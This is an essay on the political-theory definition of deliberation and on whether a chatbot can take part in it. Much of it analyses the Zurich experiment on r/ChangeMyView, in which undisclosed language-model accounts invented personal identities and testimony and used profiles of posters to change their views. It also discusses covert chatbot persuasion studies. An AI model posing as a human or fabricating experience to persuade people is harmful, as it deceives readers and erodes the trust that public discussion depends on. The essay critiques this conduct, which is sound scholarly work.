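# Deliberation as non-coercive communication that prompts reflection, and whether a machine can take part in it

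## The definition and its origins

In political theory, deliberation is communication that prompts people, without coercion, to reflect on their preferences, values and interests. It is the central idea of deliberative democracy, a family of theories holding that a law is legitimate partly because the people who must live under it, or their representatives, have talked it through. Deliberative democracy is usually contrasted with aggregative democracy, which rests on counting votes. The political scientist Joseph Bessette coined the term "deliberative democracy" around 1980, and the philosophers Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls and Joshua Cohen developed much of the early theory. Public bodies and researchers have since tried deliberation in thousands of minipublics, which are small groups of citizens, usually picked by lot, who meet to deliberate on a public question.

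The political theorist Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors worded the definition in 2010 in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (page 65). They adapted it from page 76 of *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), by the political theorist John Dryzek, whose own test was reflection on preferences. The definition concerns only what happens to the listener and by what means, not the speaker.

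### The parts of the definition

Suppose that a town council proposes to close a shopping street to cars, and that a shopkeeper on the street is against it.

"Communication" includes much more than argument. A speech at a council meeting counts, as does a leaflet, an old photograph of the street, or a neighbour's story about a child on a bicycle. The recipient need not reply, but thinking with no outside prompt does not count. The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls weighing other people's perspectives in one's own mind "deliberation within", and under the 2010 definition communication must prompt this weighing to count as deliberation.

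The verb "induces" makes the definition causal. A speech must cause reflection to count as deliberation, however eloquent it is, and even a clumsy speech may well qualify if it makes someone reflect. The same words can be deliberation for one listener and not for another, so a transcript alone is not enough to show whether deliberation occurred. If the shopkeeper would have reconsidered anyway after a week of watching the traffic, the leaflet did not induce the reflection. Applying the definition to a real case therefore requires some measure of reflection, and preferably a comparison with people who never received the leaflet.

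Reflection means reconsidering one's own views and the grounds for them, whether or not the views then change. A shopkeeper who still opposes a proposal, but for a reason she has now checked, has reflected. Switching sides because everyone else in the room has raised a hand does not count as reflection. Whether someone's opinion changed is therefore weak evidence of whether they deliberated, though it is what surveys pick up most easily.

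Preferences, values and interests differ. A preference is what someone would choose now. The shopkeeper, for example, would vote to keep the cars. A value is what she holds to be good or right, perhaps that children should be able to walk to school safely. An interest is what she would judge good for her after full reflection, and it may conflict with her preference if most of her customers come on foot. Interests are the hardest of the three to observe because nobody ever finishes reflecting. Much of the point of deliberation is to get people to examine their preferences in light of their values and interests.

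The last term to explain is "non-coercive". In *Deliberative Democracy*, the introduction to the field's main handbook, Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define coercive power as the threat of sanction or the use of force, which moves people against their will. If the shopkeeper's landlord hints that her lease depends on her vote, the definition excludes the exchange, even if it makes her reflect hard. Bächtiger and colleagues concede that no real conversation is wholly free of such power. Even vocabulary carries traces of it, as when "mankind" was the usual English word for humanity. Non-coercion is therefore a regulative ideal, Immanuel Kant's term for a standard that nobody can fully meet but that people can still use to judge how close a practice comes.

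Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, without threat or force, so it falls outside the handbook's account of coercive power. But Dryzek excluded it too. On the first page of his book, quoted in Hammond's *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* (2025), he contrasts persuasion with "coercion, manipulation, or deception". Taking the 2010 wording literally, with "coercive" in its handbook sense, therefore gives a more permissive test than Dryzek's.

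### From the better argument to testimony and jokes

The ban on coercion goes back to Habermas. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), he described a public whose members, in principle at least, debated common affairs under "the authority of the better argument", regardless of rank or office. He later extended this historical account into a general claim that anyone who seriously tries to reach an understanding with another person already presupposes that the argument will decide the matter. On this view, a speaker who offers to convince a shopkeeper but keeps a threat in reserve is no longer trying to convince him.

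Habermas also wrote the presuppositions out as rules, which Hammond reproduces. Everyone competent to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may prevent a speaker from exercising these rights. Theorists call a discussion that satisfies all these rules the "ideal speech situation".

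Scholars disagree about what the rules are for. Hammond argues that later scholars turned them into a specification for events, in which random selection provides equality, briefing papers provide reasoning and trained facilitators provide fairness. In 2023, Habermas called this reading of his work a "persistent misunderstanding". For Hammond, deliberative democracy is a political culture that resists domination, and a well-run citizens' assembly is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This is a convincing reading of Habermas, but people can still use the rules to judge how far an event falls short of them, which is the ordinary use of a regulative ideal.

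Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders raised a different objection in the 1990s, to the word "argument". They said that deliberative theory favoured the style of the academic seminar and the people who had mastered it. Sanders asked for room for testimony, in which people describe their perspective and experience in their own words. Young added greeting, storytelling and rhetoric, which can include humour. Bächtiger and colleagues report that most deliberative theorists now accept this criticism and speak of offering "relevant considerations" rather than reasons. Habermas had also moved some way in this direction, and by 1990 he was writing that feelings play the same role in moral justification as sense perceptions play in justifying facts.

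Dryzek's definition incorporates the critics' point. If talk is deliberative because it leads people to reflect freely, then its form does not matter. A joke that lets a councillor see the absurdity of her own position has prompted reflection, possibly faster than a report would have. However, Dryzek required that the joke or story not coerce and that it connect the particular to the general, so a story about one child on a bicycle has to bear on how safe the street is for others.

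Bächtiger and co-authors (2010) observe that the broader approaches, which admit rhetoric and storytelling, often relax or drop the requirement that speakers be sincere. Goodin makes a more general complaint in his 2018 chapter, *If Deliberation is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing*. The original ideal was a cooperative search for consensus through a respectful exchange of reasons among free and equal participants. He argues that theorists have stretched it until it often looks like "a fractious struggle to strike a deal". His complaint has some force against the 2010 definition, which doesn't mention sincerity, respect or consensus. But a broad definition does harm only when people hear the word "deliberation" as praise, and Mansbridge later proposed a way to prevent that.

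### The mutual definition

The handbook's definition differs from the 2010 one, though Dryzek and Mansbridge are two of the handbook's four editors. Bächtiger and colleagues define deliberation there as "mutual communication" in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests and reflect on them, and they limit it to "matters of common concern". Mansbridge had used the same wording in her chapter of the World Bank's *Deliberation and Development* (2015), again as an adaptation of Dryzek's page 76. The two definitions adapted from that page give different results in some cases.

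The newer definition has no non-coercion clause. Mansbridge moved non-coercion to a separate list of standards for *good* deliberation, together with reason-giving, mutual respect and equal voice. Her reason is practical, since "bad deliberation" would be a contradiction in terms if the standards were part of the word's meaning. An observer who saw a landlord intimidating tenants at a council meeting would have to report that no deliberation took place. Keeping the standards separate lets the observer give a more informative report, that deliberation took place and went wrong in a particular respect.

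Mansbridge does not insist on this point as a matter of principle. She allows that one could treat non-coercion as intrinsic to deliberation, because persuasion is essentially non-coercive. In 2012 she and eight co-authors had made mutual respect intrinsic to it, arguing that people who deliberate together must treat each other as originators of reasons and claims. In the World Bank chapter, she wants less argument over how to define deliberation and more attention to what makes it good.

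The phrase "matters of common concern" excludes private questions, such as whether the shopkeeper should retire, but not the street closure. The word "mutual" changes the result in the most cases. Mansbridge explains that it requires some two-way communication, and adds that any mutual deliberation will include deliberation within the minds of the individuals involved. An argument about AIDS among passengers on a bus in Malawi qualifies because many of the passengers weighed, at least minimally, what the others said. A song and dance performance by advocates for the homeless at the United Nations headquarters does not, because the audience communicated nothing back to the performers. Under the 2010 wording, the performance would have been deliberation for any diplomat who later reconsidered the issue.

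A society deliberates through many connected forums, media and conversations, which theorists call a deliberative system. Mansbridge accepts that one-way communication, such as a performance, can contribute to this system as long as somebody in it replies.

The preface to *The Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the contributors' disagreements about the definition. The chapter on catastrophic risks stays close to Habermas and well-justified argument. The chapter on legislatures, governments and courts puts the quality of the resulting decision ahead of mutual respect, and those on everyday talk make a case for stories and emotions. The contributors agree that good deliberation consists of giving reasons, in whatever form, and listening to one another. Simone Chambers likewise asks for participants "willing to revise preferences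 in light of discussion", in a definition that an essay on the website Politika uses to show Habermas's influence on the field. Listening and willingness to revise are required of everyone in the conversation, including whoever is speaking.

### Binding decisions and democratic ideals

Some theorists define deliberation even more narrowly. For Joshua Cohen, it means weighing reasons in order to make a decision. Dennis Thompson goes further, reserving the word for discussion that leads directly to *binding* decisions. He accepts that this definition excludes Deliberative Polls, the weekend gatherings James Fishkin organizes for randomly selected citizens to discuss a public policy, from deliberation in the strict sense.

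In the World Bank chapter, Mansbridge explains that these theorists care most about the legitimacy of the state, which backs its decisions with force. She agrees that a forum's importance depends greatly on its power to make binding decisions. She also grants that the word "deliberation", which goes back to a Latin root for a pair of scales, still suggests a decision, since careful weighing would have little point if no choice ever followed. But she does not make a binding decision part of the definition, or even a standard of good deliberation. That seems right, because on Thompson's usage two word-for-word identical discussions of the street closure could differ in whether they were deliberation, depending on what powers the council had given each group beforehand.

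Deliberative democracy differs from deliberation in that it includes ideals the short definition omits, such as reason-giving. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson hold that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, both to reach a justifiable decision and to express mutual respect. They point out that nobody seriously suggested settling the decision to go to war by trading votes, or logrolling.

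Another ideal is equality. Early theorists asked for equal influence, until Jack Knight and James Johnson showed in 1997 that this would require bad arguments to move people as much as good ones. They proposed equal *opportunity* to influence instead, which is no less demanding, since they argued that achieving it in full would take equality of resources, including wealth and education. A gifted orator who prompted a silent crowd to reflect, without threats, would fully meet the 2010 definition but would hardly meet these ideals.

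Bächtiger and colleagues treat all these ideals as regulative, meaning worth aiming for even if they can't be fully achieved, and complain that many critics refute deliberative democracy by showing that nobody achieves it. Equal power, the ideal behind voting, is just as far out of reach, since whoever words the referendum question has more power over the result than the typical voter. This answers the charge of impossibility well, but it works less well against Chantal Mouffe, the best-known defender of agonistic democracy, which makes open conflict central to politics. Mouffe objects to aiming for the ideal in the first place. If every discussion rests on some exclusion of power, she argues, then holding up a power-free discussion as the goal helps to hide the exclusions that remain. A defender can reply that the ideal also lets people name an exclusion as a fault. Which effect is stronger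 probably varies from one forum to another.

### A machine as the speaker

Dryzek and Mansbridge wrote these definitions with human speakers in mind. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language, and a chatbot is a conversational product built on one.

Suppose the shopkeeper tells a chatbot, on the evening before the council meeting, that closing the street will ruin her business. The chatbot asks how her customers reach the shop. She starts to type "by car", then stops because she realizes she does not know. She writes that her real worry is the morning delivery van. The chatbot asks whether she would object to a closure that began at ten. She goes to bed still opposed to the current plan, but for a different reason and with an amendment in mind.

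This was deliberation by the short definition, because the communication led her to reconsider a preference and the grounds for it, and nobody threatened her. The chatbot only had to produce the text. A sceptic may object that, by this reasoning, a printed questionnaire could deliberate with her too. A defender of the definition should accept the point, with the small correction that the questionnaire would not be doing anything, since the deliberation lies in the communication and its effect on her.

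The requirement that deliberation be "mutual" is harder to assess. On a thin reading, the exchange meets it, because messages went both ways and the chatbot's second question took up the shopkeeper's reply to the first. But Mansbridge expects deliberation in the minds of the individuals involved, and on that fuller reading the chatbot has to reflect too. Its output depended on what the shopkeeper wrote, as it would if it were weighing her words, but we can't tell from the exchange whether it reconsidered a view of its own, or had one to reconsider. If it did not, only the shopkeeper reflected, and the episode was closer to a prompted form of what Goodin calls "deliberation within". The exchange could still contribute to a deliberative system, since she will take her amendment to a meeting where other people can answer her.

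The chatbot in this example is a questioner and leaves the person to make the claims. A machine can also be an arguer, which gives reasons and evidence for a conclusion. Then it matters whether the evidence is true and whether the machine's operator chose the conclusion in advance. A machine can also be a mediator, which takes in what several people have written and drafts a statement for them to judge. A mediator may not need to reflect, even under the mutual definition, because the people can reflect on one another's views through the draft.

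A machine participant speaks for a position in the discussion, alongside people or in place of them, and the demand for mutual reflection is hardest to avoid in this role. Habermas's first rule admits every subject with the competence to speak and act. A language model produces fluent speech, but the rule is of limited help in deciding whether to admit it because it contains no test of what makes something a subject. Claiming that the model has equal standing with the citizens in the room would require a separate argument.

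## What "non-coercive" rules out: the undisclosed chatbots on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling them that a machine was writing. The forum's moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025. It is a useful test of the short definition because whether it counts as deliberation depends almost entirely on the word "non-coercive". The comments were communication, and some readers seem to have reconsidered their views. If this was not deliberation, the problem must be how the comments prompted that reflection, yet nobody threatened or forced anyone.

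### The experiment

Anyone on r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, can post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge the opinion in at least one respect. If a reply persuades the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards the replier a "delta", the mathematical symbol for change. Members don't have to give their real names, but the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments.

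*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes the researchers' method. They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalization condition, they also had a profile of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model further trained on comments that had won deltas. The system generated sixteen candidate replies to each post, and another model chose among them in a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

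Many of the comments included an invented life story, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes several. One account wrote "as a Black man" about the Black Lives Matter movement, another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, and a third gave a long account of surviving statutory rape at fifteen. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out a comment with an invented Hispanic wife and an immigration history for half a dozen of her relatives. His *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) also reproduces part of the prompt that the researchers had planned to use. It allowed any persuasive strategy "except for deception and lying about facts and real events" but also let the model "make up a persona" with past experiences, so the researchers apparently did not count inventing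 a speaker's life as lying about facts.

These inventions were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 42.9 percent of them, the account claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that were still on the forum. They reported that 18 percent of their comments on these posts won a delta in the personalization condition, 17 percent in the generic condition and 9 percent in the community-aligned condition, compared with 3 percent of people's direct replies.

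It is unclear how much of that gap was due to the machines. The Decoder put the totals at 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent. That is still well above the human rate but far below the headline figures, probably because the researchers' analysis left out more than half of the posts. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in Pursuit, criticises the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or how the forum's reward system works. Willison argued that the comparison might show only that fabrication helps, since the machines were free to invent experiences while the human debaters mostly had to rely on their own.

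*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four more recent experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, mainly because they produced more information more quickly. Language models can therefore win arguments without inventing personal details, such as a wife, though these may have helped on Reddit.

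### The responses

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, after the experiment had ended. They apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it. They said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and they called the forum an ethical setting for such a study because its members ask for arguments against their own views.

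The moderators were not persuaded, and they complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Search Engine Journal reported that they also objected to the team's switch from the "values based arguments" the ethics commission had approved to personalized ones, without going back to the commission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) includes the moderators' quotation of the university's first reply, which said that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. The commission had given the principal investigator a formal warning, but it considered suppressing the results disproportionate and outside its powers.

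That position changed within the week. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had given the team non-binding advice to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee announced stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Swissinfo reported that a data protection official was considering whom to investigate over the profiling.

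### Reflection without a threat

A delta is better evidence of reflection than a changed answer in a survey, because a poster can award one for reconsidering an opinion without giving it up. In a thread the researchers reprinted, about whether teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more, the poster awards a delta with thanks for help in considering "factors that I previously ignored". Some posters will have awarded deltas only out of politeness, and nobody can now check how long the changes lasted. But unless nearly all 137 deltas were insincere, the comments made some people reflect.

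The accounts also had no coercive power in the handbook's sense. They could not fine, ban or expose anyone, and a poster who disliked a comment could ignore it. If "non-coercive" means only "without threats or force", the exchanges that prompted real reflection were deliberation.

It matters whether an AI wrote a comment when the comment relies on personal experience. One reader commenting under Retraction Watch's article asked why it should matter, since the effect came from the words and everyone on the forum was pseudonymous anyway. This challenge is fair, and nearly right about the comment on teachers' pay, because a poster can check that argument without knowing who made it. It is wrong about the shelter worker, whose claim to have seen the harm firsthand moves readers only if they believe that somebody saw it. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young wanted deliberative theory to admit testimony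 because people's experience tells others things they could not work out for themselves. Invented testimony looks the same on the page but can't do this, because nobody had the experience it describes.

Four kinds of influence are easy to confuse. Persuasion means offering people considerations they can weigh for themselves. Coercion means using threats or force to make them act against their will. Deception means deliberately giving them a false belief. Manipulation, as defined earlier, works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. It includes deception used to steer someone, but it can also work without any falsehood, as flattery can when every compliment is true.

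The Reddit experiment mixed persuasion with deception. A theorist can fault it only by interpreting "non-coercive" more strictly than the handbook does, or by adding another requirement.

### Lies and other anti-deliberative speech

The shortest repair is to list the kinds of speech to exclude. Dryzek names lies, threats and commands as anti-deliberative by their nature, unlike jokes or stories, which may or may not prompt free reflection. An observer can often apply this list to a transcript. It rules out the chatbots' claims about the shelter worker, the survivor and the Hispanic wife, because they were lies.

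The researchers published a statement that they knew to be false, and they meant readers to believe it. They had allowed invented personas, they read each comment before it was posted, and they knew that no program had ever worked at a shelter. Someone could argue that a language model cannot lie, because lying requires a speaker who believes the statement to be false, but that would not excuse the researchers.

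The list works less well for comments without an invented identity, which were more than half by Jaidka and Ahmed's count. A comment that argued about tax and made no claim about its author contained no lie. It still misled, because readers of a forum that forbids AI comments may reasonably assume that a person wrote every comment. If "lie" is stretched to cover this silence, the list is no longer short or easy to apply.

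### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas's theory can account for silence. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished two ways of using language to get people to act. In communicative action, a speaker seeks an understanding that the listener is free to refuse. She claims that what she says is true and appropriate, and that she means it, and the listener can challenge any of these claims. In strategic action, the speaker uses whatever works to get the response she wants. Strategic action can be open, as when two firms bargain by threatening to walk away. It is concealed when the speaker pretends to be seeking an understanding, and Habermas calls it manipulation if the pretence is deliberate.

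A speaker engaged in concealed strategic action has an aim that she cannot declare without defeating it. The researchers came close to admitting to such an aim when they said that disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. They may have meant only that people behave differently when they know they are being observed, not that the arguments would have failed. Even so, everyone who comments on the forum implicitly offers to answer for what they write, and nobody could have answered for the chatbot's claimed experience as a shelter worker.

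The distinction also explains why the harm went beyond the posters. This kind of deception works only where people generally trust one another to mean what they say, and it reduces that trust. Sarah Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would now trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

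Habermas sorts speech by the speaker's orientation, and it is doubtful that a language model has one. The natural alternative is to consider the orientation of the people who wrote the instructions and built the tournament, and they plainly wanted deltas. This works on Reddit because few steps separated the researchers from the comments. It would work less well for a commercial chatbot whose persuasive habits came from training that nobody fully planned.

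The other difficulty is that human members of r/ChangeMyView also want deltas. A student who enjoys debating may attack an opinion that she secretly shares, and by a strict reading she is acting strategically too. But everyone there knows that the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so readers can't safely infer that someone who replies disagrees with it. They can still infer that the person replying is human and that "I work at a shelter" is meant seriously.

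### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Philosophers who write about manipulation start from the influence itself rather than the speaker's attitude to understanding. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, in which the manipulator covertly subverts another person's decision-making, typically by exploiting a weakness in it. They had in mind companies that use people's data to target them, and the personalization condition closely fits that description. The posters did not know that a program had read their history, and the researchers reported that no user ever said they suspected AI was writing the comments.

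This account covers undisclosed authorship as well as outright lies, so it does better here than Dryzek's list. It is less clear that what was hidden made the comments persuasive. Everyone could see that they were attempts to persuade, since that is what the forum is for. Profiling the posters invaded their privacy and was the most disturbing part of the design, but it made almost no measurable difference. The success rate was 18 percent with profiles and 17 percent without, with wide margins of error on both. The experiment had no condition in which the accounts disclosed that they were machines, so nobody can say how many deltas depended on concealing it. In trials on conspiracy beliefs, a chatbot changed minds both when people knew it was an AI and when they thought it was human.

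Manipulation can also happen in full view. A friend who says "after all I've done for you" is not hiding anything, but the guilt still works. Other accounts therefore hold that manipulation works by bypassing reason. Robert Noggle, who has written the standard survey of the subject, describes this view and its main problem, which is that much manipulation works through a person's reasoning. Someone who believes the shelter worker is real and gives her report extra weight is reasoning quite well from a false premise.

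Jaidka and Ahmed used a version of the bypassing view, treating manipulation as the structured triggering of mental shortcuts. They had a language model code the comments for eight such shortcuts. About 44 percent of the comments invited readers to judge how common something is from a vivid case, and about 40 percent relied on resemblance to a stereotype. In one comment, a chatbot claiming to work in tech argued against rule by the educated by saying it had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

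The coding agreed closely with two human raters, but it does not establish that the comments bypassed anyone's reason, because Jaidka and Ahmed coded what the comments contained and not what readers did with them. They also had no count of the same shortcuts in human comments from the same threads, and people often use anecdotes when they argue online. Their comparison with earlier studies of the forum is more informative. Most of the counter-arguments people write there contain no claim to authority, whereas nearly all of the machine comments contained one. Three-quarters of the machine comments cited outside sources, and almost two-thirds appealed to experience, which the machine did not have.

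Noggle prefers the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery. A manipulator tries to get someone to make what the manipulator regards as a mistake, whether in belief, emotion, attention or the weight given to a reason. This account fits the invented personas better than the other two, because the researchers knew that the shelter worker's testimony deserved no weight and let readers give it some. But trickery, like hidden influence, seems to require someone who plans it, and an operator may have no such plan.

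The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a definition of AI deception and manipulation that doesn't depend on intentions. He calls a machine's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with more information and time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse in those conditions. A member of r/ChangeMyView could have applied something like this test after April 26. The poster on teachers' pay can ask whether the argument still seems good now that he knows a machine may have written it, and it probably does. A poster persuaded by the shelter worker has to disregard the testimony and consider whether the rest of the comment is still convincing. Tarsney's test therefore separates comments that deserve different verdicts, which the criteria of hidden influence and non-disclosure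 fail to do. However, its verdict depends on what a hypothetical reader would endorse, and people can disagree about that.

Under the literal 2010 wording, the experiment produced some deliberation. Under Dryzek's stricter test, which also excludes manipulation and deception, the comments with invented life stories did not qualify, and the rest are open to doubt because they did not disclose that a chatbot wrote them. The stricter test gives the more sensible result, since it is hard to see why a theory concerned with people's free reflection would rule out a landlord's hint but allow made-up testimony.

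### One point put in five ways

The differences are easier to see with a single point. Suppose that someone who favours closing the shopping street to cars wants the shopkeeper to consider that most of her customers come on foot. He might put it in any of these ways:

- A question: "How do most of your customers get here?"
- An argument: "The council counted last month, and most of your customers walked. Closing the street should cost you little."
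- Flattery: "You have the best head for business on this street, so I'm sure you've already seen that your customers walk."
- A falsehood: "I have a shop in the next town. Our customers walk too, and my takings went up when our street closed." He has no shop.
- A threat: "Your customers walk, so you have no reason to object. Your landlord wants the closure, and your lease is up in the spring."

In the table, "yes" means that the account excludes the remark from deliberation, or counts it as manipulation.

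| Remark | Coercive power (handbook) | Lies, threats and commands (Dryzek) | Strategic action (Habermas) | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Bypassing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | no | no | no, if he wants to know | no | no |
| Argument | no | no | no, if he will hear a reply | no | no |
| Flattery | no | no | yes | yes, if she misses its purpose | yes |
| Falsehood | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
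| Threat | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The landlord makes the threat openly, and it works because the shopkeeper is thinking clearly about her lease. It is therefore not manipulation on either of the last two accounts. Replacing "non-coercive" with "non-manipulative" would rule out the Reddit chatbots but allow the landlord's threat, so the definition needs both terms.

Only Habermas's distinction excludes all three objectionable remarks, but applying it requires knowing the speaker's motive, as the first two rows show. If the man already knows how her customers travel, and his question is the first line of a script for wearing down shopkeepers, the same eight words are strategic, and she cannot tell from hearing them. An observer would have to guess at a person's motive but can often read a machine's written instructions, and the most damaging evidence about the Reddit accounts came from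 the prompts. But a prompt does not record everything a model learned in training, so a harmless prompt does not rule out strategic communication.

### Power in ordinary language

A more radical objection is that all of these accounts are wrong to look for power in particular acts by particular speakers. Michel Foucault argued that power is present in every social relation. In his view, it works less through threats than through the categories people come to use to describe themselves, and through arrangements that let some people observe others without being seen. The profiling on Reddit is a small example. The researchers' prompt had the model choose each poster's political orientation from a fixed list of progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown. The posters could not see or dispute the label they were given.

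The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton made a related argument about deliberation in 2017, that inequality enters a forum with the language people speak there. Formal equality does not help someone whose way of talking carries less prestige, or who has to describe her situation in terms that others chose. In one of the Reddit comments that Jaidka and Ahmed reprint, the account explained such a term to the poster, saying that "First Nations" recognizes continuing sovereignty and is not a literal claim about who lived somewhere first. That may well be right, but much of a dispute can depend on who gets to explain what a phrase means, and this explanation came from an account with no stake in the land and no history with the people.

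Bächtiger and colleagues treat non-coercion as a regulative ideal, a standard that communication can approach without fully meeting. The term can therefore be useful even if power is in all language and no communication is wholly free of it. Foucault's position was fairly close to this. In a 1984 interview he called Habermas's idea of communication without coercive effects utopian, but said the task was to find rules and practices that would keep domination to a minimum. Cases can also be compared by how close they come to that minimum.

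If the Zurich team had asked the moderators first, labelled the accounts as AI, and dropped the personas and the profiles, the only remaining objection would have been that the models wrote fluent, educated English, with whatever advantage that brings. A regulative ideal allows for shortfalls that people cannot avoid, such as the history of their vocabulary, but the team could have avoided inventing the shelter worker.

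### Who could coerce through a machine

The Reddit accounts had no means of punishing anyone, but other chatbots could be used to coerce people. The landlord could have a chatbot deliver the hint about the lease, and a benefits office could give a chatbot the power to suspend payments. In both cases the coercive power belongs to the operator, who controls the lease or the money and acts through the chatbot. If the benefits chatbot made a threat that nobody had ordered, the claimant would still be under the same pressure, and the definition is about what happens to her.

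An operator could also hide the aim of a chatbot that people know is a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not that their own assistant had been instructed to persuade them. This is a purer case of hidden influence than the one on Reddit, where the attempt to persuade was open but the use of chatbots was hidden.

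The covert version moved attitudes very little, by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Other participants, as part of a final survey, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the case, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations. Four in ten of the people with the covert version never came across the argument because they talked about other things. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it usually did so in passing, and users noticed enough to rate it as slightly more biased and to be less willing to keep using it.

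Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But an institution can force people into one. An employer could require employees to talk with the company's chatbot about an upcoming union vote during the working day, and a benefits office could require a conversation about a welfare reform before it releases a payment. In such cases, the survey's larger figure would be the better guide to what might happen, although its participants took part for pay, not under threat.

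Whether such a conversation could still be deliberation depends on what the institution compels. Courts summon jurors under threat of a fine, and few people conclude that jurors cannot deliberate. The threat compels them to attend but leaves them free to reach their own views. A compulsory chatbot conversation might be defensible on the same terms if the claimant could disagree without penalty and knew it. That condition is hard to meet when the system records every answer, because a claimant who suspects that staff will read the transcript has a good reason to type whatever she thinks they want to hear, even if nobody ever reads it.

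## A citizens' jury in Queensland and the measurement of reflection

A citizens' jury is a minipublic in which a dozen or so people question witnesses for a few days and then recommend what to do. In 2000, researchers at the Australian National University ran one in Far North Queensland on the future of a dirt road. Nothing suggests that anyone threatened the jurors, and they filled in their surveys privately. It is harder to establish whether they reflected and, if so, what prompted them to.

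### The Bloomfield Track

The Bloomfield Track runs for 30 kilometres through the Daintree rainforest, and only four-wheel-drive vehicles can use it. When a bulldozer cut it in the 1980s, protesters buried themselves up to their necks to stop the work. Fifteen years later the two sides were still making much the same claims. Environmental groups said mud washing off the track was killing the coral reefs below, and its supporters said the isolated communities at the northern end depended on it.

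The organisers chose twelve jurors at random from different sections of the region's population. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) describes the jury's four days. On the first day, the jurors took a bus along the track. On the second and third, they questioned an engineer, a planner, two environmental scientists, a representative of the tour operators, two mayors, a local councillor and a lecturer in Aboriginal studies. They spent the fourth discussing the evidence and writing their recommendations.

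The jurors completed surveys before they started, at the end of the third day and at the close. They ranked five options for the road, ranging from sealing it with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) explain in *The Ends of Deliberation* that the jurors also sorted 42 statements about the track on a nine-point scale from "most agree" to "most disagree", before and after deliberating. The researchers had taken the statements from interviews, the media and parliamentary reports.

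Over the course of the jury, the number of jurors who ranked closure first rose from two to seven, and the number who ranked it last fell from seven to zero. Eleven of the twelve ended up ranking bitumen last, including both jurors who had originally preferred it. The five who did not choose closure wanted to keep the track open under strict management, but agreed that proof of damage to the forest or reef would change their minds. One juror moved against the trend, from closure to leaving the track as it was.

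The jurors' reasons changed too. On a scale from −4 to 4, their average agreement that erosion was permanently damaging the reefs fell from 1.4 to −0.8. Coral survey results that had been public for years showed no such damage. The case for access also weakened, because the jurors learned that the government was upgrading an inland route, and one noted that locals liked the coast road because it was "relaxing".

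The speaker's identity affected how jurors received an argument. The mayor of Douglas Shire had campaigned against the road in the 1980s, and many jurors were ready to discount whatever he said. He surprised them by agreeing that the reef claim was weak. He then argued that each small improvement to the track would bring more traffic and building, which would create demand for the next improvement. The jurors had not considered this, and it became one of the main reasons for closure.

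### When the jurors' views moved

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that attitudes changed more during the "information" phase, when the jurors saw the track and heard witnesses, than during the formal discussion at the end. They concluded that much of the change came from "deliberation within", and that theorists had paid too much attention to talk.

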